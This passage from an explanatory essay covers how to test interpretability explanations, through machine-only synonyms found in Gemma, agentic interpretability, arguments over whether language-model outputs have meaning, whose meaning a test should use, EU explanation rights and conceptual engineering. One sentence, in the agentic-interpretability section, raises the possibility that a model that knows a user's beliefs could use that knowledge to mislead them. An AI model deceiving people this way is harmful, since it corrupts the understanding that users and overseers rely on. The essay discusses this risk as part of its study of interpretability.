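Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap. Across seven concepts, including flattery and wrong answers, new words closed an average of 92% of the corresponding gap.

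The researchers then asked Gemma what its new words meant. To check a reply, they substituted it for the new word in the request and looked for the same change in behaviour. Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the single-sentence word. Although this seemed wrong, asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length to 15.8 sentences, which closes 65% of the gap. "Lack" also worked on Gemini, a larger Google model that had never been exposed to the new word, cutting its median answer from 37 sentences to 4.

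Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*. Another is "unrivaled", which made Gemma's answers more flattering. In conceptual-role terms, "lack" and the new word play similar parts in Gemma's behaviour, although "lack" doesn't mean "brief" in English. If Gemma explained the new word to Gemini as "lack", Gemini would give short answers, so the communication would succeed, but a person reading the exchange might expect answers with something missing. An explanation may therefore pass a test on a second model even if people can't understand it.

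In this test, longer descriptions of the new words closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 25% for the first synonym Gemma gave. But the test measures only how a description affects a model. To find out whether a description informs people, we would have to ask them to predict the model's answers from it.

### Explainers with a picture of their user

An AI system that explains something in conversation also has to interpret the user's replies. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that language models use these replies to build a picture of what the user knows and has misunderstood. The model would then choose its next explanation as a good teacher does, and offer help without being asked. The aim of this approach, which they call agentic interpretability, is for the user to form a better picture of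 the model in turn.

For example, if the daughter asks where to buy a handrail, the model could infer that she takes "frail" to mean "unsteady" and tell her that the prediction has more to do with her mother's medicines. Unlike the protocol of Ciatto and colleagues, this could catch a mistake she hasn't noticed.

We could test how well the model predicts her use of "frail" by asking it which of ten patients she would call frail, and then asking her. If it predicts five of her answers correctly before the conversation and nine afterward, it has learned something about her received meaning. Kim and colleagues concentrate on testing the user. They suggest that a person who has learned one of the model's concepts should be able to predict how the model will apply it to new examples.

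Kim and colleagues recommend using language models as stand-ins for the user during development, because this is fast and cheap, but they consider it critical to test whether the conversations help people with real tasks. Such tests are difficult because the user's replies shape the explanation, so two people who begin with the same question may receive different explanations. A simulated user may also understand words, such as "lack", that a real one would not. Kim and colleagues add that the approach may be unsuitable where a model might deceive people. Knowing accurately what someone believes would also help a model to mislead them.

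### Does the agent have to grasp a meaning?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models don't mean anything by what they write. The argument has two premises:

1. What someone produces has a literal meaning only if they have the right kind of intentions.
2. Language models don't have such intentions.

They support the first premise with the case of Sita, who sees something in a window and says "A bat is stuck in the window." She believes it is the animal, but everyone else can see it is a piece of sports equipment. Her listeners would naturally take her words in the sense that makes them true, yet what she said seems false, so her intention appears to determine what "bat" means here. They think words with only one sense need intentions too, because any string of letters could belong to many possible languages and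 something has to connect the speaker to one of them. The intention needn't be conscious, as long as Sita's concept of the animal explains why she said "bat".

They support the second premise by pointing out that a language model processes numbered fragments of text and learns to predict the next fragment. The same kind of network can learn from proteins or brain scans, so they doubt that the model can represent the fact that its data are language. They also say that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whichever sense it has. That is true of the numbers the model starts with, but its later layers add information from the surrounding words, so its representations of "bat" in "cricket bat" and "fruit bat" differ. This answers one of their reasons, though it doesn't show that the model intends anything.

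Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words inherit their meaning from the community that wrote its training text. Similarly, someone who has read one false sentence about the mathematician Peano can still refer to him by repeating his name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with Kripke's condition that people who borrow a name must intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition. Mandelkern and Linzen think any such intention must be very slight, and they see no clear argument that a model couldn't have it. Cappelen and Dever's theory, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye also discuss, doesn't require an intention at all.

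Piantadosi and Hill appeal to conceptual roles, suggesting that a model means what we mean by "and" if it uses the word according to the rules of logic. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern without expressing anything.

Lederman and Mahowald compare language models to photocopiers, which have no intentions but produce meaningful copies. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies are meaningful, because a copy preserves the original's meaning, but they deny that a language model is sensitive to meaning. They imagine a community that writes the same sentences as English speakers but means very different things by them. A model trained on that community's texts would be identical to one trained on ours. An externalist could accept this and still conclude, as Putnam did about Twin Earth, that the two models' words have different meanings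 rather than no meaning.

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, readers supply the meaning of a language model's text by treating it as if a competent speaker had written it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this *ersatz meaning* and accept that people can learn true things from it. But the model would not have intended any meaning that could serve as the target meaning of its explanation, so we would need a different target, such as what the developers meant by displaying the sentence or what the variable tracks.

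Their argument also suggests that a model doesn't understand what it reads, since they deny that it has even implicit beliefs about what words mean. But an agent may not need to understand an explanation to serve as a test explainee. A crash-test dummy feels no pain, yet engineers can use it to predict injuries because they have compared its readings with what happens to people. Likewise, an agent that doesn't understand "frail" could help predict how a doctor will respond if its answers reliably match hers.

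If the agent doesn't grasp the meaning, though, we have less reason to expect the match to continue in unfamiliar cases. A doctor who understands "frail" can generally apply it to an unusual patient, whereas an agent that had only picked up a correlation might misapply it. We can test the agent on such patients, whatever we think about its understanding. If the explanation is meant for the agent itself, as with the hospital's scheduler, we can check directly whether it books the appointments the hospital wants.

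### When an agent's score is evidence about people

An agent's score is evidence about people if both respond similarly to the same kind of explanation, and the best way to find out is to test both on a sample. Treviso and Martins's machine layperson agreed well with people on film reviews, but relying on it to choose among the four explainers for sentence pairs would have led them to pick the one that worked worst for people. A low machine score also doesn't establish that an explanation will fail people. With one explainer, which worked with a different classifier, people recovered 79.25% of the labels for sentence pairs and the machine only 71.5%.

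The comparison should cover individual answers as well as averages. If an agent and a doctor each classify 80 of 100 patients correctly as frail or not frail, they may give the same answer for all 100 or for as few as 60, depending on how many of their mistakes overlap. The agent's score should also fall when it receives the wrong explanation or none, since otherwise it may be answering without using the explanation. Agreement with clinicians who use Fried is no evidence of how the daughter will read "frail".

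Even if an agent usually understands explanations as people do, its scores can become a poor guide to what people understand once developers use them to choose explanations. Suppose developers write 1,000 versions of an explanation and keep the 20 that the agent does best with. Some will be clear to everyone, but others may score well because of a quirk in how the agent reads, as the word "lack" would if the aim were to convey brevity. Developers are more likely to find such a quirk as they try more versions, so they need to test the final 20 on people even if they have already compared the agent with people on ordinary explanations.

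## Whose meaning should a test of interpretability use when explainees differ?

Developers who test an explanation on people have to decide how to score those who interpret the same word differently. Suppose the hospital has retrained its network so that the variable now responds mostly to frailty. Ten people read "frail" on the screen, look at the records of 20 new patients and predict which of them the system will call frail. Six take the word to mean everyday weakness and predict correctly for 60% of the patients. Three use the Fried phenotype and get 90% right, and one uses the Rockwood index and gets 75% right.

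| Whose meaning the test uses | How to calculate the score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Each explainee's own | (6 × 60 + 3 × 90 + 1 × 75) / 10 | 70.5% |
| The majority's | The six who hear everyday weakness | 60% |
| An expert definition (Fried) | The three who use it | 90% |
| The worst-served explainees' | The group with the lowest score | 60% |
| The whole distribution | 60% for six people, 90% for three, 75% for one | No single score |

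If the developers require 80% before they release an explanation, this one passes against the Fried definition and fails against the others.

### Choosing among the targets

A test can't use each explainee's own meaning to score whether she understood the word, because everyone would get full marks. But it can check whether the system behaves as her reading leads her to expect, which is what the 70.5% average measures. The average is useful for comparing two explanations, though only one of the ten people, the Rockwood reader, scored close to it.

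The majority's meaning is a natural choice for a label that everyone sees, but it depends on whom the developers recruit. If they add five more clinicians who use Fried and also get 90%, eight of the 15 readers now use Fried. The majority score rises from 60% to 90% and the average rises to 77%, although the explanation hasn't changed.

An expert definition avoids this problem, and it suits a hospital that trains its staff to use that definition or displays it on the screen. It also suits readers who defer to experts, as long as they know what the experts mean. In other cases, the 90% score measures how useful the label would be to people who read it as Fried does, and seven of the ten don't. The developers also have to choose which expert's definition to use, and the score would be 75% with Rockwood's.

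Scoring the worst-served group makes sense when a misunderstanding could seriously harm someone. In the example it happens to give the same result as using the majority's meaning, but if the Rockwood reader had got only 50% right, the worst-served score would have been 50%, based on one person and 20 patients. The lowest score in a test also tends to exaggerate differences between people. If ten readers each have a 70% chance of being right about any patient, the lowest of their ten scores will average about 54% by luck alone.

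The target can determine which explanation the developers choose. Suppose they consider replacing "frail" with "weak and unsteady", and a second test gives 72% for the six readers, 74% for the three who use Fried, and 70% for the one who uses Rockwood.

| | "Frail" | "Weak and unsteady" |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 70.5% | 72.4% |
| Majority | 60% | 72% |
| Readers who use Fried | 90% | 74% |
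| Worst-served group | 60% | 70% |

Developers who care only about readers trained in the Fried definition will keep "frail", while the new label does better on the other three scores. The whole distribution shows this trade-off, but the choice of label also depends on who acts on the explanation. The gain for relatives is irrelevant if only clinicians trained in Fried use the screen. But if the daughter has to decide about an operation based on what she reads there, it is hard to justify a label she understands badly by pointing out that a geriatrician understands it well.

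The developers could show each group its preferred label. But the doctor and the daughter would then be reading different explanations of the same prediction, and might not realise it when they talked.

### The audience in European law

Legislators have also had to choose an audience. Article 15(1)(h) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, at least when the decision involves no human and affects them significantly.

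The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. According to the Viennese court that referred the case, the information she received showed very good credit, although the assessment had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. She could therefore have understood the information perfectly and still been wrong about how the system had assessed her.

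The Viennese court had appointed an expert, who proposed giving CK information that an accountant might have found very useful. The expert thought she needed at least the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she was given for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the expert added a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and the six months after hers.

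The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company has to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in a form that lets the person affected express her point of view and contest the decision. She is therefore the explainee, and her task is to challenge the decision. But the explanation must also be true of the system, so her own reading of it doesn't determine whether the company has given her the correct content.

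The Court of Justice's press release about the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), mentions one way to do this, which is to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Ana's bank, for example, could say that it would have approved her loan if she hadn't missed a payment. She could then check whether she had missed it.

If a company says that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An official with the full formula can check things that CK can't, while CK may know that one of the inputs is wrong, so a test for one of them wouldn't be a good test for the other.

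The judges also had to deal with several meanings of "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions of the GDPR use words for "useful", the Romanian version a word for "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish versions words that stress importance. The English and German words can mean either that the information is easy to understand or that it has a certain value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary and took all of them into account. It could do so because information can be useful, important and easy to understand at once. The same approach wouldn't work for "frail", because the 83-year-old patient meets the Rockwood definition but not Fried's.

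None of this determines whether CK herself has to understand the explanation or whether it is enough that most customers would. The EU's data protection authorities, in their 2018 transparency guidelines, took "intelligible" to mean that an average member of the intended audience should understand the information. Among our ten readers, the average member is probably one of the six who hear everyday weakness. If the hospital says its intended audience is clinicians who use Fried, the average member scores 90%.

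The EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. Under Article 86, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rule on fully automated decisions, it can apply when a human made the decision with the system's help.

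Annex III includes systems that assess creditworthiness, so Ana could probably use this right. The hospital's network is more likely to count as a medical device, which is high-risk under a different annex that Article 86 doesn't cover.

On a plain reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for Annex III systems, which are in Chapter III, from that date to 2 December 2027. It didn't amend Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, under "Remedies", as the European Commission's *Article 86* shows.

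It is less clear how much Article 86 covers before December 2027. The rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III, so a company could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until then. Most high-risk systems already on the market on that date will come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

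Consumer groups want the explanation to be judged by what people can do with it. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of European consumer organisations, argues that Article 86 must enable consumers to challenge AI decisions effectively. But Article 13 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, such as banks, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The bank's staff and Ana are both explainees under the Act, and an explanation the staff can use may not satisfy Ana's right to an explanation.

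### Arguing about how to use a word

Legislators can decide who should understand an explanation, but the hospital still has to decide which definition of "frail" is correct. Some philosophers think this choice can depend on what we need the word for, as well as on what people already mean by it.

In *Gender and Race: (What) Are They? (What) Do We Want Them To Be?* (2000), Sally Haslanger called this kind of inquiry analytical, and later *ameliorative*, because it aims to improve our concepts. She wanted a concept of gender that would help people identify and fight injustice. She proposed, roughly, that women are people whom a society subordinates because it takes their bodies as evidence of a female role in reproduction. On this definition, a person nobody subordinates isn't a woman, even if everyone calls her one. Philosophers call the wider project of assessing and revising concepts conceptual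 engineering.

In later work, Haslanger distinguished among the concept people think they are applying, the one their practice follows, and the one they ought to use. A school, for example, might officially count pupils as late after a set time while its teachers follow a more lenient rule. The hospital could officially use the Fried phenotype while its nurses tick "frail" for patients who came by ambulance. In an ameliorative inquiry, which seeks the concept they ought to use, staff would ask which patients the ward needs to identify, and why.

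In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell described how ordinary disputes can raise this question. Their example, taken from Peter Ludlow, is an argument about whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete, after a sports network listed him among the century's greatest. The two sides agree about how fast he ran and how many races he won. They may even use "athlete" in different senses, one of which covers horses, so that both say something true. Yet the dispute seems real. Plunkett and Sundell suggest that each side is using the word to recommend a way of using it, and they call this *metalinguistic negotiation*.

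The hospital's clinicians could be doing the same when they disagree about the 83-year-old. In 2011, Chalmers proposed testing such cases by banning the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Without "frail", the clinicians agree on every fact about the patient's condition. They may still disagree about whether she should get one of the ward's few places for a medicines review. If the ward gives these places to "frail" patients, the clinicians have a reason to argue about the word.

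This helps with Fodor and Lepore's worry that people who mean different things by a word can't contradict each other. Plunkett and Sundell can accept that and reply that such people can still disagree, because they can want incompatible things. But their account doesn't fit every dispute. Burge's patient gave up his belief about his thigh as soon as the doctor corrected him, so he wasn't negotiating. And two clinicians who both think "frail" stands for a single underlying condition are disagreeing about medicine, even if nobody can settle the question yet.

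If the clinicians are negotiating, the developers need to know what the label is for, because studying usage more closely won't give them the target meaning. Rockwood's definition may suit a label that selects patients for a medicines review, while Fried's may suit one that selects them for strength training. The developers can get this wrong, for instance by choosing a definition that doesn't identify the patients who benefit.

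The usual objection to redefining a word is that it changes the subject. P. F. Strawson made this objection in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to replace vague everyday concepts with exact ones. Strawson compared this to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart.

The objection is clearly right about some redefinitions. In the earlier example with the porter, the system called 50 patients frail because they had come by ambulance, but 30 of them were not frail. The hospital could make all 50 labels true by announcing that "frail" now means "came by ambulance". Readers who accepted the announcement would predict the system's labels perfectly, but a doctor who wanted to know which patients were frail would learn only which ones had come by ambulance.

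It is less convincing against a hospital's change from Fried's definition of frailty to Rockwood's. Clinicians use both to find patients who are likely to cope badly with illness or treatment, so we would normally say that the hospital had changed its definition of frailty, not that it had stopped talking about frailty. Defenders of conceptual engineering often appeal to a shared purpose of this kind. Haslanger also replies, on externalist grounds, that an improved definition may reveal what a word applied to all along, but this works for "frail" only if frailty is a single condition.

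Even a good redefinition doesn't change what people understand by a word. In *Fixing Language* (2018), Cappelen argued that we have little control over what our words mean. A hospital can stipulate a definition for its own screen, but the six readers who take the label to mean everyday weakness will keep scoring 60% until someone tells them about the definition. If the developers announce that Rockwood's definition is now the correct one and test only readers who know this, they will have measured how well the label and the announcement work together.

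### Explaining to a representative

Some software engineers build the audience into the definition of an explanation. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compared four earlier definitions and combined parts of three of them. Under their definition, an explanation $E$ is information that helps a representative $R$ of a target group $G$ understand a matter $X$, in a context $C$ and with a goal $\theta$. The representative has the background knowledge and abilities typical of the group. For a smart coffee machine, the groups might be consumers, maintenance workers and software developers.

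One of the earlier definitions required an explanation to *make* any representative of the group understand. Leue and colleagues require only that it contribute to understanding, since people often need several exchanges before they understand. But in their requirements for explainable systems, they say that a good explanation must be correct and must measurably help "any representative" of the group. If the members of a group differ, helping every possible representative is much harder than helping one.

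Suppose each of our ten readers would predict 65% of the cases correctly with no explanation. The word "frail" then raises the Fried readers' scores by 25 percentage points and the Rockwood reader's by 10, but lowers the other six readers' scores by 5. The average gain is 5.5 points.

| Target group | Does "frail" help a representative? | Does it help any representative? |
|---|---|---|
| All ten readers | Yes, if we pick one of the four who gain | No |
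| The four who use a medical definition | Yes | Yes |
| The six who hear everyday weakness | No | No |

The result depends on how the developers group people. Grouping by job puts the two clinicians together although they define "frail" differently. The developers could avoid this by grouping people by how they read the word, but they would have to find out each person's reading before assigning her to a group. A group's representative can also resemble no one in the group, like a reader who scores 70.5%.

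The definition is still better than calling an explanation interpretable without saying for whom. It separates correctness from understanding, and it requires anyone who claims that a system is explainable to say to which group and for what goal. But it doesn't specify which meaning of "frail" the representative should reach, so the developers have to add that themselves.

### What a test report should state

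Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, proposed that developers publish a standard set of facts about every explanation method, including its intended uses, its intended audience, and the kind and level of background knowledge that audience needs. They distinguish knowledge of machine learning from knowledge of the subject, which is useful here because a geriatrician may know only the subject and an engineer only machine learning.

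A report on a test should also state the target meaning and how much the explainees disagreed. For our invented test, a report could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Explainees | Ten people who read the ward's screen, four of whom use a medical definition of frailty |
| Target | The Fried definition, because the ward uses the label to offer strength training; chosen before the test |
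| Task | Predict which of 20 new patients the system will call frail, with and without the explanation |
| Disagreement | Six hear everyday weakness (60% correct), three use Fried (90%) and one uses Rockwood (75%); everyone scores 65% without the explanation |

To fill in the last row, the developers must find out how each person reads "frail" separately from how well that person predicts the system. They could use the earlier sorting test with borderline patients, before showing people any of the system's output. They can't assume that everyone with a high score used Fried, because some may have guessed well or noticed another pattern.

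They could also summarise the disagreement as the chance that two randomly chosen readers share a reading. Ten people form 45 possible pairs. The six readers who hear everyday weakness make 15 matching pairs and the three who use Fried make three, so the chance is 18/45, or 40%. That is within the range Marti and colleagues found for animal names. A hospital couldn't tell from this figure who was right, but it could see that the average hides different readings.

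Developers need to choose the task as carefully as the target. Someone may be able to predict the label without knowing how to challenge it. If the explanation is meant to satisfy a right like CK's, the developers could put an error in some records and see whether people find it and say how it affected the decision. The six readers might do better at this than at predicting the label, since a relative often knows that a patient walks every day when the record lists her as unable to walk.

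The developers should record their target before they see any results. Otherwise they could run the test, notice that the Fried readers did best, and report that people understood the explanation 90% of the time. A hospital that bought the system for patients' families would then be misled, even if every number in the report were accurate.
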